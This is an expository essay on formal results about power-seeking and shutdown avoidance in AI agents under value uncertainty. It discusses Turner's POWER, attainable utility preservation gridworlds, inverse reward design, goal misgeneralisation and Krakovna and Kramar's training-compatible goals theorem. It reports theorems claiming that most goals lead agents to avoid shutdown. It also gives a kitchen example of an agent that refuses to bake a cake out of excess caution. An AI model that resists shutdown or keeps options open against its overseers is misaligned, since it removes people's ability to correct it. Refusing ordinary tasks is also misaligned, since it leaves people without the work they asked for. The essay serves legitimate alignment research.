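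The simplest fix on Thorstad's list is to multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. An agent built this way is no longer indifferent to people, so if the fix works, it does so by making the theorem's main assumption false. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly recommend either giving the agent the right incentives in regions where people live or not building agents that maximise a utility function. They and Thorstad disagree mainly about how hard this is.

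### Two ways for an average to be flat

Now suppose the agent has a value posterior instead of a single utility function. Each value hypothesis scores every region, and the mean reward for region i is

Ū_i(s) = p₁U_i¹(s) + p₂U_i²(s) + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first hypothesis and U_i¹ is the score it gives the region. The mean is also a sum over regions, so an agent that will learn nothing more fits the model exactly, with Ū in place of U. It is indifferent to a region if the mean reward is flat there. This happens if every hypothesis is flat there, and it can also happen if hypotheses that care a great deal cancel each other out.

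Suppose an agent could dig up a peat bog for fuel worth 1, and there are two equally likely hypotheses about the bog. Under one, people treasure it as a habitat and destroying it loses 10. Under the other, it spreads disease and destroying it gains 10. The fuel is worth 1 under both. Apart from the fuel, destroying the bog has an expected value of 0, so an agent that has to decide now digs it up for an expected gain of 1.

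If the agent can first find out which hypothesis is true, it will dig in one case, for a gain of 11, and leave the bog alone in the other, for a gain of 0. That averages 5.5, so waiting is better unless the loss from delay is more than 4.5. If the bog didn't matter under any hypothesis, digging would gain 1 whichever one was true, and even a tiny loss from delay would be a reason to dig immediately.

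Economists call the 4.5 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for cases such as building on wilderness that nobody could later restore.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but the third theorem shows that near cancellation is enough. If the habitat hypothesis has a probability of 0.51 and the disease hypothesis 0.49, destroying the bog loses only 0.2 on average, which is less than the fuel is worth. An agent that can't learn more will dig up the bog, even though under both hypotheses the bog matters ten times as much as the fuel.

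The same problem arises in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In its simulations, a designer writes a reward function for a world of grass, dirt and targets, then sends a robot into a world that also contains lava. The robot treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. Since the training world had no lava, this evidence is equally consistent with reward functions that punish lava and ones that don't. If the robot's prior for the value of lava is symmetric around zero, the mean reward for lava is zero, and a robot that maximises mean reward will drive through lava whenever that is the shorter way.

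Planning with the mean would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample hypotheses from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. It then entered lava much less often than a robot that took the designer's reward function literally. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected asking the designer further questions to work better.

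### When one hypothesis in a hundred decides

Cautious planning isn't the only thing that can protect a region. An agent that simply maximises expected reward may leave a region alone because of a single unlikely hypothesis. Suppose using up the region gains 1 under hypotheses with a total probability of 99 per cent and loses 200 under one hypothesis with a probability of 1 per cent. The expected change is

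0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = 0.99 − 2 = −1.01

so the agent leaves the region alone, just as the taxi driver without an address avoids the ring road.

This protection depends on the size of the gains and losses. If using up the region lost 50 instead of 200 under the unlikely hypothesis, the expected change would be +0.49, and the agent would go ahead. It would also go ahead if better technology raised the gain under the other hypotheses from 1 to 10, since 9.9 − 2 = 7.9. An unlikely hypothesis can also lead the agent to use up a region. If doing so gained 200 under the 1 per cent hypothesis and lost 1 under all the others, the expected change would be +1.01.

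The calculation also assumes that we can measure all the hypotheses on one scale. Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that is certain of it, but it gives that function 100 times as much weight in an average. Suppose a designer rescales every hypothesis so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Using up the region can then lower the score under the unlikely hypothesis by at most 1, which lowers the average by at most 0.01. The agent will therefore spare the region only if using it up would raise the score under the other hypotheses by about 0.01 or less. So whether a small minority of hypotheses can protect anything depends partly on the choice of scale, which data about people's behaviour may not settle.

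### Values that no hypothesis represents

Uncertainty about its values won't lead an agent to protect a part of the world that doesn't matter under any of its hypotheses about those values. This would most plausibly happen because all the hypotheses leave out the same thing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world in which people want more of several attributes, but limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had made the same point informally, saying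 that an optimiser will often set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot fall below zero, the optimiser raises the first two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total of all four rises at first and later falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

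Averaging over hypotheses helps here only if they leave out different attributes. If one hypothesis includes revenue and engagement and another includes engagement and diversity, the mean reward depends on all three, and each gets some protection. Neither hypothesis includes well-being, so the mean reward doesn't depend on it, whatever the probabilities are. More data will not help, because learning only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has.

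If an agent builds all its hypotheses from the same measurements, the hypotheses are likely to omit the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their robot needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. If the robot could describe terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, and its reward had to be a weighted sum of those amounts, probably no reward function it could consider would match what the designer wants.

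An agent that has learned from people would very likely consider some hypothesis on which people matter. It could more plausibly lack any hypothesis on which something narrower matters, such as a microbe nobody has studied or a custom nobody has written down. The Benson-Tilsen and Soares theorem applies to these narrower gaps too, because a region in their model can be arbitrarily small, provided that the agent can act on it separately and its score is added to those of the other regions.

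Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could keep every attribute its objective omits at its present level, but it would then have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people could revise the objective as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can make people steadily better off if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They add that the robot must not hinder people's ability to make the revisions.

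## What changes when the uncertainty is the agent's own?

An agent that will learn nothing more about its values acts on the mean reward. If it expects to learn more, it also has a reason to prepare for more than one possible reward function. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli analyse a simple case in which an agent acts under uncertainty for a while before a person tells it the true reward function.

### Acting before the message arrives

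In their model, the person knows the true reward function and the agent has only a probability distribution over reward functions. At some step t, which may be random, the person sends the agent the whole reward function in a single message. Until then the agent learns nothing about it, and the agent can't affect whether or when the message arrives. The agent is like a cook before a restaurant opens, who doesn't know what the first customer will order but knows what customers tend to order and can prepare for a range of dishes.

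After the message, the agent can simply follow an optimal policy for the reward function it has learned. The harder question is what it should do before then. Suppose the message arrives when the agent is in state sₜ. Its total discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) × [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*(sₜ)]

The agent has to average this over its reward distribution. Before the message, its moves cannot depend on which reward function is true, so each R(sᵢ) averages to that state's mean reward, R̄(sᵢ). After the message, its moves can depend on the true reward function, so the last term averages to the mean of the optimal values. Rearranging the formula for POWER gives

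average of V*(sₜ) = R̄(sₜ) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(sₜ)

and substituting this into the total gives Theorem 2.7:

value = (1 − γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)

The agent's value is therefore the discounted mean reward it collects up to the message, plus the discounted POWER of the state it is in when the message arrives. If the timing or the path is random, the agent averages over those too.

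The theorem requires bounded rewards but not symmetry. However, POWER now uses the agent's own posterior over values as its reward distribution, so a state has high POWER only if the agent could do well from there under hypotheses about its values that it finds credible.

### The two doors under uncertainty

Suppose the agent at the two doors believes that the rewards of A, B, C and D are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If it will never learn more, it expects 1/2 from A and 1/2 from whichever of the other three it picks, so it is indifferent between the doors. If it will learn the rewards after going through a door, each door is worth the POWER of the state behind it, which is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so it goes right. (If it could learn them before choosing a door, it would expect 4/5.)

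If a hundred agents know their rewards, and those rewards are drawn from this distribution, about 75 of the agents go right. A hundred uncertain agents with this distribution as their posterior over values all go right if they expect to learn the rewards in the room. If A stands for shutdown, all the uncertain agents avoid it, including the roughly a quarter who would have discovered that A was best. The model leaves out an important possibility, that a person's attempt to switch an agent off might give the agent evidence about its values.

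The message also has to arrive in time. If the agent must leave the room after one step, before the message comes, it has to pick B, C or D blindly, and the right door is again worth only 1/2. The right door also takes one step longer, so discounting lowers its value more. With no reward outside the final states, the left door is worth γ × 1/2 and the right door γ² × 3/4, so the agent goes right only if γ is above 2/3.

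Reducing the value of every state behind the right door by some amount c, again without discounting, affects the two groups differently. An uncertain agent that expects to learn goes right as long as c is below 1/4. At c = 0.2, all such agents still go right, along with about 55 per cent of those that know their rewards. At c = 0.3, none of the uncertain agents go right, but about 45 per cent of the others still do. A small change in c can therefore change the behaviour of every agent that shares the same posterior.

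*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related result about an agent that can refine its own values, for example by splitting an option it had valued as a whole into finer parts. Refinement raises expected utility because the agent can choose among the parts instead of committing to their average. Each further refinement adds less as the agent uses up the most valuable distinctions. The gains shrink in a similar way with the doors, where the best of one, two, three or four final states averages 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5.

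### Mean reward against POWER

Proposition 2.8 covers cases where only one part of the agent's value matters. If every state has the same mean reward, or if γ = 1, a policy is optimal before the message exactly when it maximises the expected discounted POWER of the agent's state when the message arrives. If every state has the same POWER, a policy is optimal exactly when it maximises the mean reward collected up to the message. If mean reward and POWER are both the same in every state, or if γ = 0, every policy is equally good.

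The first case covers every exchangeable posterior over values, because every state then has the same mean reward. So if an agent with such a posterior expects to learn its true reward function, it acts only to position itself until then.

A perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) ignores the mean reward it collects before the message, however many steps it waits, because any finite wait is negligible beside an unlimited future. If γ is below 1, the factor γᵗ⁺¹ is smaller the later the message arrives, so the agent behaves more and more like one that will never receive it.

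The γ = 1 result also depends on the message being certain to arrive. Suppose A has a mean reward of 0.6, B, C and D are as before, and the agent in the room learns the rewards in time only with probability q. The right door is then worth 0.5 + 0.25q, so a patient agent goes right only if q is above 0.4.

Theorem 2.9 covers a message that has the same chance p of arriving at every step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend this assumption when we know only the average wait, which is 1/p steps, because it adds the least further information. The agent can then forget about the message and solve an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward function

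R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × average of V*(s)

and the discount rate (1 − p)γ. This also makes planning much easier, since efficient methods exist for ordinary Markov decision processes but probably not for problems with hidden information in general.

For example, suppose the agent may wait in the room for as long as it likes, at no reward, and γ is 0.99. The room's average optimal value is 0.99/0.01 × 0.75 = 74.25, so its R′ is 74.25p. The R′ of B, C or D is 0.5(1 − p) + 50p, or 0.5 + 49.5p. The room's R′ is higher if p, the chance per step of hearing from the person, is above about 0.02. The agent then waits and achieves nothing in the meantime. If p is lower, it picks a final state blindly. At γ = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.22.

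Agents usually learn more gradually than this. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), a decision maker chooses between two rewards and estimates the uncertain value of one of them from a series of noisy observations. Delaying the choice is often optimal, particularly if the rewards are hard to tell apart at first and the penalty for waiting is small. If the quality of the observations depends on where the decision maker is, it may even be better to approach a reward that currently looks slightly worse in order to see it more clearly. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's model doesn't include this motive, because the agent's position doesn't affect what it learns.

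### Two gridworlds

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used their model to evaluate attainable utility preservation (AUP), an existing method meant to stop an agent from causing side effects that its designers forgot to forbid. An AUP agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of other reward functions, compared with doing nothing. Designers can draw these other reward functions at random, without knowing which one is right.

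The experiments used two small grids where an agent earns a reward for standing on a goal square. In the first, Options, the quickest route requires pushing a crate into a corner, from which it can't be retrieved. In the second, Damage, a person paces across the agent's route. Each AUP agent's penalty used 20 random reward functions, while the comparison agent maximised only the task reward.

The researchers scored each agent on reward functions neither had seen. An agent's score was the reward it collected in its first ten steps plus the discounted optimal value of the state it had reached, as if a person had corrected it at that point. The discount rate was 0.996, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 250.

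One test used the reward function the designers presumably had in mind, with 1 for the goal and −2 for the side effect. AUP scored 472 points more than the comparison agent in Options and 495 more in Damage. With the signs reversed, so that the side effect was desirable, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points less. It had kept the ability to pursue either goal, with a delay of ten steps if the side effect turned out to be wanted.

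On 1,000 random reward functions the results were weaker. In Options, AUP did better on 780 of them, and its average advantage over all 1,000 was 15.59 points. In Damage, it did better on only 493. The median difference there was −0.03, but the average was +1.22 because AUP's largest wins were much bigger than its typical losses. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli say they do not know why Damage differs.

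These scores suggest that leaving options open helps an agent that will receive a correction, at least in tiny worlds. They do not establish that AUP is the best policy for such an agent, and the theory treats gains in power differently from AUP. Proposition 3.3 rewrites the agent's objective as the mean reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss of average optimal value relative to a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. A gain counts as a negative loss, so the agent earns a bonus for becoming more able to pursue the goals it considers possible, whereas AUP penalises gains and losses alike.

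We cannot tell from the grids how much this difference matters. An additional experiment removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty, so that the agent was penalized for gains in ability and rewarded for losses. The agent behaved exactly as before in both grids.

It also matters whose options the agent preserves. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and similar methods protect the agent's own options, whereas its proposal gives priority to limiting harm to the recipient of the agent's care. Preserving the agent's options does not necessarily protect other people. For example, a robot that locks everyone out of a workshop may keep all its own options open while closing off everyone else's.

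Designers also have to decide how heavily to weight the penalty. In Proposition 3.3 the weight depends on p, the chance of a correction, and is 1/9 if p is 0.1, but in AUP designers choose it by hand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a successor to AUP, adjusts the weight while the agent runs and gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations. It also allows other scores in place of the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary reward functions.

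### Votes and averages

In Damage, AUP did better on average but worse on slightly more than half of the reward functions. The theorems about most reward functions differ from the behaviour of an uncertain agent in a similar way. Turner and colleagues describe the probability that an action is optimal as a measure of "median" optimal value, whereas POWER depends on the mean.

An appendix gives an environment with independent, uniform rewards and γ = 1 where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The school leaver's choice between trade school, which keeps three careers open, and college, which keeps two, has the same figures if each career's value is uniform between 0 and 1.

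Now suppose the school leaver doesn't know which career is best and will find out in the first year at either school. Neither school has any reward of its own, so by Theorem 2.7 the choice depends only on POWER. With γ = 1, the school leaver should go to trade school, even though college is the best first step under two thirds of the hypotheses. In those cases, starting at trade school only delays the best career. Starting at college rules out the best career under the remaining third, for an average loss of 1/4. A one in three chance of losing 1/4 is an expected loss of 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

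With discounting, the delay also counts against trade school, whose POWER becomes 1/2 + γ²/4. That exceeds college's 2/3 only if γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.70, and the uncertain school leaver still takes the detour. At γ = 0.8 it is 0.66, and college is better. Two thirds of informed school leavers should go straight to college at all these discount rates. The same is true at γ = 1, because Turner and colleagues define optimality there as the limit of optimality at lower discount rates, so a detour never ties with the direct route.

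The result in the appendix also holds under slight discounting. Independent, uniform rewards give every state the same mean reward, so Proposition 2.8 applies at every discount rate. POWER also changes continuously with γ. So if γ is close enough to 1, an uncertain agent that will receive the message after its first move still chooses the move that is optimal for a minority of its hypotheses.

An agent that maximises expected value can also choose the side with fewer options when it thinks the other side is probably better. Suppose an agent at the two doors gives a probability of 0.9 to A being worth 0 and the best state on the right being worth 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.1 to A being worth 1 and everything on the right being worth 0. Even if it will learn the truth in the room, the right door has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the left door 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent goes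 left.

### Dollars or hours

Averaging over hypotheses requires a common scale, and the agent's choice in that example depends on which scale we use. If we rescale both hypotheses so that their best state is worth 1, the right door is worth 0.9 and the left door is still worth 0.1, so the agent goes right. Rescaling doesn't change how many hypotheses favor each door, because it leaves each reward function's best option unchanged. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses this fact in a proof.

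*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of how hard it can be to find the right scale. An assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. One reward function, based on what Alice says, subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. The other, based on her past choices, subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

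If both reward functions are equally likely, the mean reward subtracts 5 per dollar and 5 per hour. The assistant then books the five-hour flight, which is not the best under either hypothesis. But we could equally well rescale the reward functions so that a dollar has the same value in both, or so that an hour does.

| Scale | Mean cost per dollar | Mean cost per hour | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|---|
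| Numbers as given | 5 | 5 | five hours, $2 |
| A dollar counts as 1 under both | 1 | 4.56 | one hour, $9 |
| An hour counts as 1 under both | 4.56 | 1 | nine hours, $1 |

The probabilities and each hypothesis's ranking of the flights are the same in all three rows. If Alice always books her best flight, the assistant can't tell from her bookings which row is right, because rescaling a hypothesis doesn't change the flight it predicts. The assistant needs some other reason to think that a dollar, or an hour, matters equally under both hypotheses. The taxi driver without an address had such a reason, because a minute of the passenger's time is presumably worth about the same whatever the address.

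Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the problem to adding up the utilities of different people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports maximising a weighted sum of utilities, which gives an outcome that nobody can improve for one person without making it worse for another. The flights in all three rows of the table meet this condition. But any positive weights give such an outcome, so the theorem doesn't determine which weights to use.

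For an agent that expects to learn, the scale of rewards under each hypothesis affects both POWER and mean reward. If rewards are much larger under one hypothesis than under the others, POWER mostly measures how well the agent could do under that hypothesis, and the agent may give up options that matter under the rest. We therefore need to set a scale for the hypotheses before we can use a theorem about an agent's value posterior to predict what the agent will do.

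### Keeping options while still learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied this problem in an agent that acts while it is still learning what people want. They argue that such an agent cannot learn everything first, since nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. In their view, the agent should collect reward now, learn more about the reward function, and stay able to pursue whichever reward functions might still be correct.

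The planning method is a variant of AUP that penalises only losses of ability and applies the penalty when the agent picks an action, instead of building it into the reward for a whole plan. The agent can therefore start on a plan with large effects and pause before a step that would close off an option. It could then seek more information.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot undo any step. In one test, one reward function gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. They wanted the agent to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop.

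An agent that added the two reward functions always made toast, because combining them into one left the planner with no uncertainty and so no reason to keep the cake option. Another method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates the behaviour that each reward function would produce, mixes the results in random proportions, and infers a reward function that would explain each mixture. This method and a close variant were the least likely to let toast outweigh cake, although agents using them sometimes inferred that dough was bad and did nothing.

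Balancing behaviour in this way makes the agent less sensitive to arbitrary units. But if toast really did matter a hundred times as much as cake, giving both behaviours similar weight would discard that information. The researchers' preference for balance is reasonable when the two numbers come from different learning methods, whose scales may be unrelated.

In another test, one reward function gave 3 for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Some methods allowed each food's value to come from either function, so their posteriors included a hypothesis with 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. Agents with these posteriors left the flour alone. Agents whose posteriors contained only hypotheses that favoured cake or toast made dough, which ruled out pasta. Both groups kept open the foods that were best under at least one of their hypotheses.

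A posterior that is too broad can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. When both sources favoured cake, one method produced a bell-shaped posterior for the value of cake, with a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which implies a probability of about 22 per cent that cake is bad. The agent refused to bake a cake so that it would remain able to serve people who dislike cake, although neither source indicated that such people were involved.

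## Does learning from data leave the symmetry in place?

A cleaning robot that people have corrected for months should have learned that a dry floor is better than spilled coffee. Swapping the rewards of those two states gives a value hypothesis that fits the corrections badly, so the robot's posterior over values is no longer exchangeable. But the corrections cover only the situations that came up. Krakovna and Kramar proved that, under certain assumptions, most of the goals that fit an agent's training still favour avoiding shutdown in situations that did not come up in training.

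### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that makes the agent's actions in the visited states optimal. The set may include the designers' reward function, but it also includes many others, and the designers cannot tell from the agent's behaviour in training which one it learned.

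Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end. The set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level, since the same moves are optimal under both in every training level. The optimal moves differ only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

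Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did that. Their agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small lead may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters.

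### A swap that training cannot detect

Suppose the trained agent reaches a state it never visited in training, where one of its actions shuts it down. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the shutdown state gives its reward once and then nothing, whereas in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, an agent in a final state keeps collecting its reward forever. From the new state, the agent can also reach recurrent states, which it can return to again and again with certainty. Let V be the expected number of visits to one of these states, with later visits discounted. If the state is one step away and the agent can stay there, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at γ = 0.9.

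Take a goal for which shutting down is strictly best. Write r_off for the reward of the shutdown state and r_on for the reward of the recurrent state. Then

r_off > V × r_on

because otherwise the agent would do at least as well by visiting the recurrent state. If V is above 1 and no reward is negative, r_off must be the larger reward. Now exchange the two. The recurrent state is worth V × r_off and shutting down is worth only r_on, so an agent with the swapped goal stays on. With r_off = 5, r_on = 0.4 and V = 10, for example, the original goal compares 5 for shutting down with 4 for staying on. The swapped goal compares 0.4 with 50.

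The agent visited neither state in training, so Krakovna and Kramar reason that the swapped goal fits its training behaviour as well as the original does. Each recurrent state with V above 1 gives a different swapped goal, because the large reward moves to a different place. If there are n such states, Turner and Tadepalli's result on retargetable procedures implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown or be indifferent to it.

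The number n depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent can go directly to a state and stay there, V is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state eventually counts toward n.

The theorem covers uncertainty about which single goal an agent learned. If n is 100 and we train a thousand robots, each of which learns one goal picked at random from the set, we should expect about 990 or more to avoid shutdown. A robot that treats all these goals as hypotheses about its values acts on their average. If its posterior is exchangeable over the new states, those states all have the same mean reward m, so shutting down is worth m, a recurrent state is worth V × m, and this robot stays on too. Without exchangeability, a single improbable hypothesis under which staying on is disastrous could make it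 shut down.

### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold:

- the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function
- training picks that goal from the training-compatible set with equal chances
- there are finitely many states and actions
- no reward is negative
- the discount rate is high
- the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

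The assumption about negative rewards matters because shutting down ends the flow of rewards, so subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether shutting down is worthwhile. If we subtract 6 from both rewards in the example, r_off becomes −1 and r_on becomes −5.6. Under the original goal, the agent shuts down, losing 1 instead of 56. After the swap, shutting down loses 5.6 and staying on loses 10, so the agent still shuts down. An agent that loses reward at every step does best to stop, and the swap doesn't necessarily change that.

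The last assumption also excludes only paths from the new state back to the training states, while the proof requires that there be no path from the training states to the new state either. Suppose the robot spent its training on a route worth 20 in total, and could at any time have opened a door to a wing containing the off switch and a charging point from the example above. The wing is worth at most 5 under the original goal, so the robot was right to stay out. Under the swapped goal it is worth about 50 before discounting for the extra steps, so the robot should have gone in. Because it stayed out, its training behaviour rules out the swapped goal.

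Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general result that covers this case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an expert could have reached a state but never did, the state's reward can vary greatly without contradicting the expert's behaviour, but it can't be high enough to have given the expert a reason to go there. The swap in the shutdown theorem always makes the new situation more valuable. So if the agent could have entered that situation during training and chose not to, that choice is evidence against the goals that avoid shutdown. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because nothing the agent does in one level can take it to another.

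### Equal likelihoods and unequal priors

Bayes' rule makes the role of the data clearer. Let h be a hypothesis on which shutting down is best and h′ the same hypothesis after a swap. Then

P(h′ | data) / P(h | data) = P(h′) / P(h) × P(data | h′) / P(data | h)

If the swap involves only states about which the data carry no information, h and h′ predict the data equally well, so the last factor is 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however much data of the same kind arrives. For example, a taxi driver may guess from a passenger's suitcase that the passenger is going to the airport, but can't use it to tell which of two hotels the passenger wants if guests at both pack alike.

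The equation applies both to an observer who is unsure which goal an agent learned and to an agent that is unsure what it ought to value. The observer's prior describes the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some goals rather than others when all of them fit the training data. The agent's prior comes from its designers or its earlier training. Krakovna and Kramar's equal-chances assumption sets the prior odds to 1 for every swap.

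An observer can also collect evidence after training. Langosco and colleagues define a posterior over an agent's possible goals given the path it takes in a new environment. If the agent runs past a coin, we learn something about how it values states that its training left open. This evidence is less useful if the new environment is the one where the agent decides whether to let itself be switched off.

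### How strong a bias would have to be

Since only the prior can break the symmetry, it helps to know how lopsided it must be. Suppose that each hypothesis on which shutdown is best has n swapped partners that avoid it, that no two such hypotheses share a partner, and that no partner is more than K times less probable than the original. Let x be the total probability of the hypotheses that favour shutdown. Their partners have a total probability of at least (n/K) × x, and this cannot exceed 1 − x, so

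1 − x ≥ (n/K) × x

Rearranging gives x ≤ K/(n + K). The hypotheses that avoid shutdown, or are indifferent to it, therefore have a probability of at least

n/(n + K)

With n = 100, this minimum is 99 per cent when K is 1, which is Krakovna and Kramar's case, 50 per cent when K is 100, and about 1 per cent when K is 10,000. A large K removes the guarantee that most of the probability lies with avoiding shutdown, but the true figure could still be anywhere between the minimum and 100 per cent.

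Using a single K for all the swaps can make the minimum too low. If the swaps have ratios K₁, K₂ and so on, and S is the sum of their reciprocals, 1/K₁ + 1/K₂ + …, the minimum becomes S/(1 + S). Suppose 99 of 100 swapped goals are each 10,000 times less probable than the original, but one is only half as probable. S is then about 0.51, of which that one goal contributes 0.5, and the minimum is 34 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

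The formula also shows why a very large number of states may not settle anything. Assume a prior that favours simple goals, halving the probability for every extra bit needed to describe one. To describe a swapped goal, we can describe the original, add c bits for the instruction to swap, and add log₂ n bits to pick out one of the n states. K is then at most 2ᶜ × n, and the minimum becomes

n/(n + 2ᶜ × n) = 1/(1 + 2ᶜ)

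from which n has disappeared. Each extra state adds a partner, but it also makes any one partner take longer to specify. With c = 3 the minimum is 11 per cent, and with c = 10 it is about 0.1 per cent, whether the agent can reach a hundred states or a billion. Some goals that avoid shutdown may of course be simple in their own right, without being a modified version of anything, and they would raise the probability above this minimum.

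### Which rewards data can identify

Some kinds of data leave rewards undetermined in more of the world than others do. For several kinds, Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions a learner could not tell apart even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same approach to methods that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. The table shows which steps between states could still have any reward.

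| Unlimited data about | Steps whose reward stays free |
|---|---|
| How an expert who makes random errors behaves | Those out of reach from the starting states |
| The exact total reward of complete runs | Those out of reach from the starting states |
| Comparisons between complete runs, with random errors | Those out of reach from the starting states |
| Comparisons between fragments of runs that may start anywhere, with random errors | Only those that can never happen |

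The data also can't rule out some changes to the reward function that never alter the optimal policy, such as adding a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracting it when the agent leaves. More generally, ambiguity is harmless when the same action is optimal under every reward function that fits the data. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

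They give no such assurance for a different environment. If the states the agent can reach there are very different, the learned reward function "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", which K represents in the bound. When rewards can depend on which state follows an action, even a change in the environment's rules can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the rules changed. This second problem does not affect reward functions that assign a number to each state.

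The last row of the table shows how designers could break the symmetry. If people can compare short fragments that start anywhere, they can compare one in which the robot lets itself be switched off in an unfamiliar building with one in which it doesn't. Those comparisons give information about the shutdown state, so a swap would change how well the hypothesis fits. The symmetry then remains only for situations that nobody asked about. In practice, the designers must think of the situation first, and the result assumes endless comparisons with errors of a particular mathematical form, which real people are unlikely to supply. Still, shutdown seems much easier to ask about than most things an agent might meet, because everyone working on the problem already has it in mind.

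### Coins, gems and keys

Experiments with small agents give some idea of what inductive biases look like. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. A goal based on colour and a goal based on shape fit the training equally well. The agent went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, about eight times as often as the red line. If we treat this as a prior ratio, with K = 8 and n = 100, the bound gives a minimum of 93 per cent. This is a loose reading because the figure describes one preference across many mazes, not how often separate training runs produce each goal. Colour and shape also have nothing to do with shutdown. Still, the result suggests that a clear bias in behaviour can be far too small to overturn a count of 100 to 1.

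Other biases are much stronger. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents misgeneralised far less when 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. A goal of collecting coins in that fifth and otherwise running to the end would have fitted the training just as well, so the learner's bias towards the more natural goal helped here.

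In another experiment, the bias favored behavior the designers didn't want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agent still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large, even though the corner was an imperfect guide to the cheese's location. Such an agent isn't optimal for reaching the cheese in training, and its own goal may not be in Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible set.

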